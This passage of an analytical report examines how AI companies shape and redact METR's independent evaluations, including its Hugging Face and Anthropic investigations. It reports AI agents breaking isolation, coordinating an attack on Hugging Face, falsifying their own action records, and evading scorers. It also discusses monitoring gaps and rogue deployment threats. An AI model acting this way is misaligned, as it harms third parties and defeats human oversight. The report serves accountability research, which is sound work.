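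METR combined what the companies gave it with its own tests, published research and the results of a separate exercise in which someone tried to defeat monitoring systems. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which included non-public information only if the companies had agreed to release it. The companies could comment on a draft of the public report but not reject it.

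METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against shutdown attempts. This finding is unflattering to AI companies. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval, and METR calls the change from those agreements a meaningful improvement.

The companies nevertheless had considerable influence before METR wrote the public text. A company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, which gave METR a reason to be accommodating while the two sides were deciding what readers could see. After approving, a company could no longer leave silently, but METR still had a reason to be accommodating because it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and would need the companies to agree to join again.

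Suppose a company planted ten suspicious actions to test its monitoring, and the monitoring missed four. METR would put this result in the private report. The company could keep it out of the public report or let METR use it there without naming the company. If METR thought the omitted result was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, it would tell readers about the redaction. Otherwise, readers might learn only that monitoring at some companies had gaps, and not that METR had a figure.

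METR says at the top of the report that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It explains in a footnote that it did not qualify this statement when companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color supporting our key claims." A hurried reader could easily take the statement to mean that the companies had redacted almost nothing. METR calls its decisions about which redactions to mention subjective. One of its key claims was that rogue deployments were already plausible, so some of the missing details would presumably have made the report more alarming, or at least more convincing.

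### Unflattering claims that METR left out

In the same footnote, METR makes the unusual admission that its reliance on strong relationships with companies affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, as well as its smaller editing decisions. METR set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

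A good editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim from any report. The same standard should apply to claims that make a company look good, but METR doesn't say that it applied it to them. Suppose a draft contains ten weakly supported side remarks, five flattering to the company and five not. If the evaluator cuts four of the unflattering ones and leaves the rest, the main findings stay the same, but the company looks better than the evaluator's own evidence suggested. No contract would reveal this, and neither would a list of the developer's redactions, because the developer never asked for the cuts.

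The reluctance to compare companies probably has a larger effect. A ranking would help customers see which developer monitors its agents better, help regulators decide whom to inspect first, and put pressure on the worst performer to improve. But a company that expected to come last in a voluntary assessment would have good reason to decline to take part, or to use its option to withdraw silently. METR may well have learned more by avoiding comparisons than by insisting on them, though the report is less useful to the public as a result.

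A reader who commented on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR needs companies for access rather than money. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to its *Updates*. Companies now need evaluators more than they did during the pilot, because Anthropic and others have since pledged, in an agreement with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company can keep that pledge with any credible evaluator, so one with a reputation for harsh reports might still lose work to a gentler one.

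METR has been willing to criticise its partners. In May 2026, it published its opinion that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). In March and October, its staff reported new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. These criticisms are more serious than the side remarks METR says it left out. They suggest that its restraint mostly affects details, tone and comparisons, although this depends on METR having described its restraint accurately.

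Admitting to self-censorship also exposes METR to criticism, because sceptics can quote the admission against every later report. The footnote is more believable than a general assurance of independence because METR took that risk when it could easily have said nothing. It also gives readers reason to suspect that other evaluators in the same position make similar compromises.

### Reports without a note

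METR does not always explain who reviewed its text. On 9 June 2026, less than three weeks before its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR (2026) published a short summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of what the model could do. METR still thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, and said a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

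In the summary, METR doesn't say whether Anthropic reviewed the text or could have blocked it. Anthropic may have had no such right, or METR may not have had room for the subject in a page of text. An explanation would have been useful because, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's conclusion relied partly on evidence from the developer that readers couldn't see. METR did say that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

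A missing note is therefore poor evidence that the company did not review the report. An evaluator that describes an edit may also look less independent than one that doesn't mention editing, only because it was more open. If readers penalize such disclosures, evaluators will make fewer of them.

METR's experience may also differ from that of evaluators with other clients and contracts. The developers' statements about work by Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio show that the companies read the texts or had power over them, but not what changed. To learn what changed, readers would need an account of each review like the one METR gave for gpt-oss, preferably from the evaluator. Apollo's newer agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to write one.

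Government institutes are more independent in one respect, because they don't rely on developers for their budgets. They do rely on them for early access to models, at least where no law compels the developer to provide it. The UK AI Security Institute has published an account of an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges the incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and promises to examine it separately. The institute was evidently able to publish something embarrassing to a developer that works closely with the British government, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic could comment on the draft or ask for cuts. The same uncertainty applies to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

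### What a record of clean reviews can prove

METR says its conclusions did not change in at least four texts that a developer could have blocked in whole or in part. These are its reports on GPT-5, gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). Anthropic's comments on that review led to small changes in wording and some improvements in method.

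The four notes make it unlikely that developers routinely rewrite METR's conclusions, but they are too few to rule out that developers do so occasionally. If developers forced evaluators to change a conclusion in half of all reviewed reports, and each case were independent, the chance of four unaffected reports in a row would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. If developers forced a change in a quarter of the reports, the chance would be 0.75^4, or about 32%. The cases are not really independent, however, since they all involve one evaluator and only two developers.

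The notes contain even less information about blocked reports. An evaluator normally publishes a note only if it publishes the report, so every report with a note is one the developer allowed to appear. Counting more notes would therefore not show whether developers block one report in a hundred or nine in ten.

If a developer demands that METR soften a conclusion and METR refuses, the likely result is no report, rather than a softened report that discloses the change. The most principled evaluators' published reports would therefore show the least interference, even if developers often tried to interfere with their work. Measuring interference would require comparing the number of assessments started with the number of reports published.

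Outsiders can't easily count the reports that developers have blocked. In a February post, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds. Information about non-public models is at the most restricted end, including when METR is evaluating them and for which developer. Only the researchers directly involved have access to it, and they use codenames when they discuss it. METR has good reasons for these precautions, since a leak could harm a developer and end METR's access. But if a developer blocked a report on such a model, most of METR's staff might never learn that the evaluation had taken place.

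The redaction statements in METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic are an improvement because METR had a right to publish them, so it no longer depended on the developer's goodwill to tell readers that something had been cut. This right makes the statements more reliable in published reports, but it doesn't help readers when a report is never published.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's agent incidents

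An inquiry that METR agreed to carry out at Anthropic shows how hard it is to interpret the absence of a report. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts.

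In August, while Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR, they found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic corrected its own account before METR had published anything about the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

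Anthropic published its account of all four incidents on 9 September and announced the agreement with METR in the same post. METR's *Updates* page listed no report from the inquiry as of 23 November, and its home page did not feature one on 5 December. METR may still have published one, because the *Updates* page also omits its November assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic and its investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face, both of which appear on the home page.

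It is also unclear how much control Anthropic has over the inquiry's result. The October terms for METR's embedded team rule out a veto, and they cover the team's assessments of incidents as well as risks, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). But Anthropic and METR agreed on the inquiry before Anthropic announced these terms. Anthropic kept its veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which also began before the announcement.

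The report is probably missing because METR hasn't finished it. Three months is not long to investigate several break-ins, particularly if METR wants to examine transcripts from outside the original search. But if Anthropic does have a veto, people outside the two organisations couldn't tell whether Anthropic had blocked the report or METR was still working on it.

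## Two investigations in which companies redacted evidence

METR has published two other investigations, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, in enough detail to show much of what each company withheld from the public text. Each company voluntarily invited METR, paid it nothing and kept the right to redact any non-public information.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking test found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

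OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still going on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and was under contract to METR. Both organizations study the risks of misbehaving AI.

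The three spent six days at OpenAI, though the original plan was for two, at the end of July. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. When they noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. In this case, letting the company read drafts improved the public report, because OpenAI responded to criticism by supplying more evidence.

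The three investigators still had far too much to read. Even if they had worked ten-hour days and had every transcript from the start, they would have had about eight minutes of one person's time for each extremely long transcript. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents mostly ran on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. Such agents can evidently understate a finding before anyone at the company reads it. In one case, an agent summarised a plainly deceptive act by one of the attackers without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators had another agent check the summary, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning. They found no specific evidence that either agent had done this on purpose.

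OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators answered seven questions about the period, including ones about the order of events, how the agents worked together, and why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their assigned tasks.

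The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had never released. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That seems a sensible precaution, but it ruled out repeating the episode under slightly different conditions, which would have been the most direct way to learn why the agents behaved as they did.

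### What OpenAI cut and what the investigators rewrote

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information, which covered nearly everything they learned on site. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. They put the paraphrases in curly braces and used angle brackets where they weren't sure what part of the original meant. OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts and part of one agent's name.

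The limit on excerpts matters because an agent's reasoning is the best evidence of its motive. A log can show that an agent tampered with a record of its actions, but a reader needs to see how the agent reasoned beforehand to judge whether it was trying to fool an automated scorer or the people overseeing it. The investigators concluded that the agents only rarely seemed to want to evade detection by humans. This is one of the more reassuring findings, and it depends heavily on how the investigators interpreted reasoning that the public mostly can't see.

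A paraphrase can preserve the content of an agent's reasoning but lose its tone. One raw excerpt reads "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". In a paraphrase of another agent's reasoning, the agent finds traces of other users and observes, "This is important." Readers can't tell whether the second agent was calmer or the paraphrase made it sound calmer. When a reader asked how typical the emotional language was, one of the investigators replied that excitement seemed common, but they had mostly looked at moments when agents made large advances and had not studied the question systematically. The full set of excerpts would have given readers more evidence, though not enough to settle the question.

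The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the language describing each redaction. A redaction statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. If OpenAI had made an important cut and the two sides couldn't agree how to describe it, the statement would have alerted readers. The statement is a useful safeguard, but OpenAI still helped word the notices about its own redactions. A company has some reason to want a say in the wording, since a careless description can reveal the secret, but it also has a reason to prefer a bland description to an informative one.

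OpenAI's influence on the rest of the wording is harder to assess. After receiving its feedback, the investigators made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Although readers can see where a paraphrase replaces a quotation, they can't tell where a sentence was softened.

The finding about tampering shows how much emphasis could matter. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified part of the record of what it did. If that rate held for all 1,300 transcripts, about 90 would be affected. The investigators add that all the falsification they saw was small in scale. A summary could lead with either the falsification or its small scale, and a company that comments on emphasis could ask to switch them without changing any numbers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for a change to this passage.

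OpenAI also wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on the investigators' work. OpenAI could comment on the investigators' account, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and so couldn't comment on it. Checking its claims was also outside their scope.

### The dispute over independence

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigation of AI misbehaviour. They admit in a footnote that they were concerned a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data on request.

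Critics who discussed the report online mostly blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the investigators. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact what it didn't like and, if the report displeased it, could refuse access next time, withdraw free model usage or not invite anyone. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free model usage. The critic said OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny, and suggested making such investigations compulsory.

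Another critic thought the investigation's scope was the bigger problem. The investigators couldn't say whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or what else the agents would have been willing to do, and they couldn't examine the later period when agents took control of some of OpenAI's own systems. Someone else pointed out in reply that OpenAI had twice let the team come back for more data.

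The critics seem right about the terms but too harsh about the result. The public report describes hundreds of agents working together to cheat, tampering with their own records and knowingly joining an attack unrelated to their assigned work. A company with full control of the conclusions would probably not have left all that in. But OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, and Hugging Face knew about it, so hiding the main facts would have gained OpenAI little. A damaging fact that only OpenAI and the investigators knew would have been a harder test. The redaction statement makes it unlikely that OpenAI removed such a fact without any notice, if the investigators considered it important. The statement doesn't cover facts that the scope kept the investigators from finding.

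The footnote on judgment calls is also more troubling than the investigators' defence allows. The investigators don't say which way any particular call went, so readers can't correct for these calls and can only trust the main findings more than the adjectives.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR spent much longer assessing how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. That is nearly 140 days of work, compared with 18 at OpenAI, where three people spent six days. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, part of which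 it reviewed separately.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, though the company could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, so for the newest models it relied on scores the company supplied.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the team shared the central judgment.

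The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

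A sceptic could therefore argue from the public numbers alone that Anthropic had barely sped up. METR is somewhat firmer in its overall judgment, partly because it had also seen evidence that readers can't see.

METR also judged that AI caused most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this estimate was subjective and uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

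### The evidence readers couldn't see

Anthropic left METR's highest-level conclusions alone but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. By Bot Mutiny's account, METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. (Algorithmic progress means getting better models from the same amount of computing power.)

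Such a table is more useful than a general warning because it shows which parts of the argument readers are missing. But METR explains that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers who see an entry such as "details of bottlenecks" know that METR saw evidence about what might slow the research down, but not how strong that evidence was or whether all of it supported the same conclusion.

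Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended them in a post that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa summarises. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he considered the details commercially sensitive and thought they could speed up competitors' research.

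This is a better reason for redaction than most. A competitor could use an estimate of how much a particular method improved Anthropic's models to decide which method to copy, and anyone who worries about AI developing too fast should be glad if competitors don't get that information. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular cut. The reason also applies most strongly to the evidence readers most need. If research speeds up because AI has removed a bottleneck, facts about that bottleneck would help both a competitor and a regulator trying to judge whether the speed-up will continue.

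METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. It told readers that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Two other disclosures are relevant to how much they should trust that judgment. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so there was no finding to redact. Dropping the check concealed more than a redaction would have, because METR itself never learned the answer. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

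In September, before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company to act as a check on it. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to step aside if it were held to accountants' standard of independence, since accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. The job offer gives this argument some support. But METR disclosed the offer, criticised the redactions and acknowledged that it could lose future access because of such criticism. Its estimate was also higher than the figure Anthropic had given the public in August.

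However, it isn't clear that Anthropic would have preferred a lower estimate. A finding that AI is rapidly speeding up its own development alarms people who worry about losing control of it, but may appeal to prospective investors in the company that makes it. That week, Anthropic disclosed in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. An outsider can't easily tell which answers from METR would have been bad news for Anthropic, so the published answer is weak evidence about how much pressure METR was under.

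### How readers filled the gap

Cotra (2026) responds to the assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but she did not work on the Anthropic project or see the unredacted report. She points out that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI causes most of the continuing speed-up.

Those reasons matter for deciding whether Anthropic has crossed its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the policy requires that progress be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but the public evidence can't settle the question. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which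 it warned may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was 25% higher than the rate in that period, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.6-fold increase by the policy's measure (2 divided by 1.25). Judging whether AI is plausibly the cause depends largely on evidence that Anthropic removed.

Cotra also works out how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, and she assumes a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour:

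labour speed-up = (algorithm speed-up)², which gives 2² = 4 to 3² = 9

She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls the result very uncertain but notes that it fits surprisingly well with Anthropic employees' reports that internal models make them about 12 times faster. Those reports came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The public report included the polls but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Besides leaving readers uncertain, redaction can therefore lead even a careful reader to rely on the weak evidence that is available.

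In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed a similar problem. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He writes that one of METR's central conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have come out otherwise, and he suggests that Congress should demand the full version. He also credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation at all, which is fair, because without it the public would have had only the company's own estimate.

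News coverage removed still more of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, and its comparison period went back to March 2024. This was an ordinary simplification, but with most of the best evidence missing, other journalists had little material to question the headline figure with.

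### Scope, evidence, tone and conclusions

OpenAI limited the scope more than Anthropic did. It fixed the dates before the work began, and those dates excluded one of the most serious parts of the agents' behaviour. Anthropic let METR study a much broader subject for eleven weeks, and the only documented restriction on scope was the cancelled check on computing power. Readers know about both restrictions because the investigators disclosed them, but neither readers nor METR can know what the excluded material would have shown.

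Anthropic went further than OpenAI in removing evidence. OpenAI cut the number of raw excerpts by at least 70%, but it let the investigators paraphrase, and the public report still describes in detail what the agents did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most important, in some cases so thoroughly that METR struggled to describe what was missing. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, since one is a count of quotations and the other is METR's judgment of importance. Still, readers can follow the OpenAI investigation's argument from evidence to conclusion, with gaps, while they can follow only the part of the Anthropic assessment that depends on benchmarks.

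The investigators at OpenAI acknowledged changing their tone after the company's feedback. At Anthropic, METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa. Anthropic could still have commented on the wording, but METR would have been free to ignore the comments.

Neither company is known to have made METR change a main conclusion. But evidence and conclusions are hard to separate, especially in the Anthropic case. METR published no figures for how much each stage of model training had sped up, and no forecasts for future models. A figure for a single stage would be evidence for the overall estimate, but it would also be a finding in itself, perhaps the one a regulator most wanted. A company that lets an evaluator share its "highest-level conclusions" can still withhold many lower-level ones.

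### What outsiders can check

| Claim | What outsiders can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face can compare the account with its own records | How many agents took part and how they organised it |
| Many tasks in the hacking test were impossible | The test itself, which is public | Which tasks the agents in the attack had received |
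| The agents mostly wanted to fool the scorer, not people | Up to thirty raw excerpts, and paraphrases of others | The reasoning in the rest of about 1,300 transcripts |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | The released models, and METR's choices in the analysis | Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models |
| AI causes about 80% of the speed-up | Staff opinions and other loose evidence | Most of METR's reasons |
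| No bottleneck is about to stop the acceleration | Very little | METR's analysis of bottlenecks |

Outsiders have already done some of this checking. The investigators at OpenAI said that the agents were wrong to believe the scorer would examine how they had reached an answer. A reader who knew the hacking test's public code pointed out that the published scorer does examine this. The agents' guess was therefore reasonable, though wrong about OpenAI's version, which makes them look less confused. Nobody could have made this correction if the test had been confidential.

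The corresponding check on Anthropic is less conclusive. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of the unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. So the most important public evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models that neither outsiders nor METR had run. If Anthropic releases those models, other researchers can check the scores by testing them, but they will have no similar way to check the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress.

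### Why two cases don't show what is normal

This section covers these two investigations because companies redacted evidence in them, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies do so. The practice varied even within Anthropic. The company removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which relied only on its internal risk report, whereas METR's November assessment drew on a large amount of confidential research data. If depth of access explains the difference, deeper investigations are likely to have more redactions, and an evaluator whose reports have none may have seen less confidential information.

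The comparison can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is more open, because the investigations covered different subjects. The one at OpenAI concerned a past incident that was already public, while the one at Anthropic concerned the research methods that give a company its lead. Separating the effect of the company from that of the subject would require at least an incident investigation at Anthropic and an acceleration assessment at OpenAI under similar terms.

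Both companies also chose to let METR in, so we can infer little from them about developers that refuse such investigations. A less secure organisation than METR might have accepted heavier edits and mentioned fewer of them.

Even in these two unusually open cases, the people who told the public what was missing had to negotiate with the company over how to describe it. No independent reader has published a comparison of the private and public versions of either report.

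## Editing of companies' own system cards and risk reports

A company writes its own system cards and risk reports, so it can change them without a contract clause. It can leave out a result or describe it favorably, and readers won't know unless the company says so or an outsider has seen the original. METR has read both the private and public versions of several of Anthropic's reports on its own models. Its reviews are the best available evidence of how far a company's published account differs from what its decision makers read.

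### Who writes and approves the documents

Anthropic named the people who worked on its October 2025 pilot report. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote it, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it internally. Bowman and colleagues described it as practice for obligations that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic redacted both the report and the internal review, so the public reads an edited version of the in-house criticism.

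Under the 2025 versions of that policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and they informed the board. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since February to the governance and review of these reports and to the rules on redaction. It also describes a review conducted before staff start using a model internally. The report includes about two pages in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well catch a muddled argument, but its approval is weak evidence of safety, since a model that was hiding misalignment would also approve.

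Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write one internal report on what a model can do and another, the Safeguards Report, on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior safety staff, reads both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The public system card draws on the same evidence but leaves some of it out, as when OpenAI summarised the Safeguards Report for GPT-5.6.

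Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee has requested delays and more data. These requests show that the people with the fullest access sometimes found the evidence management sent them insufficient. If a model's system card doesn't mention such a request, its readers see only the evidence that eventually satisfied the committee.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the approval of safety plans to corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, but gives little detail about what those bodies read.

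All these descriptions cover who approves a release or a safety plan, but they give much less detail about who decides the wording of the public document. Lawyers and communications staff probably have a say, given that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The pilot report and METR's four criteria

METR began its review of the pilot report on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave it a draft that included the proposed redactions and the text that would replace them. Anthropic asked METR to criticise the argument and to comment publicly on the redactions, provided it revealed nothing confidential. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions by four criteria:

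- Scope: what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company has given publicly.
- Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether anything removed matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic did well on all of them. It had cut relatively little, mainly technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains models and how one generation differs from the next. It marked each cut where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the surrounding text was intact. METR agreed that the details could help competitors or people intent on misuse, and thought publishing them would have brought little benefit or done harm.

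The materiality test covers only METR's disagreements with the company, but a redaction can also matter where the reviewer agrees. METR relied on redacted information when it accepted that the report's reassuring conclusion applied to Claude Opus 4.1 as well as Opus 4. Anthropic had redacted an estimate of how much more effective compute it used to train Opus 4 (a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power) and some details of how the two models differed. METR considered these the only redactions material to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had shared with METR, though METR couldn't directly verify the estimate.

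METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a capability. Another assumption concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is doing, which would mislead anyone monitoring it. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

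This seems to have been an honest mistake, and it shows that a company's private version can also be wrong. An outsider comparing the original private draft with its public edit would not have caught it. METR tried to guard against such errors by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one before publishing. It still can't publish the answers.

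Anthropic made many other changes in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared. The changes presumably improved the report, but the public saw only the final report and the milder review.

### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

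In 2026, METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model's own actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's first *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the version of 11 February. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the report. METR's second review, which has the same title, covers the version of 3 March.

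Anthropic redacted five passages from the public text and explained each in a footnote. It cited intellectual property for four of them and "public safety reasons" for the fifth. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added operational security as a reason for the fifth. METR thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. But it did not think that any of the five would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, and the redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

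Other omissions had no footnote, because Anthropic had never put the material in the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its opinion. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR, but not readers of the public report, that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

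METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included this kind of information. Its four criteria therefore cover only text that a company wrote and then cut, so a company can avoid them by leaving a problem out of the draft.

Much of the unpublished information was reassuring. METR dropped three objections after Anthropic explained itself in private. One objection concerned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic had written that it lacked confidence in the test because it hadn't got the model's best performance. METR wanted to know the score, and withdrew the objection after Anthropic confirmed that it was low. So a company can also make its own case look weaker by leaving information out, and a gap between private and public evidence doesn't by itself imply concealment.

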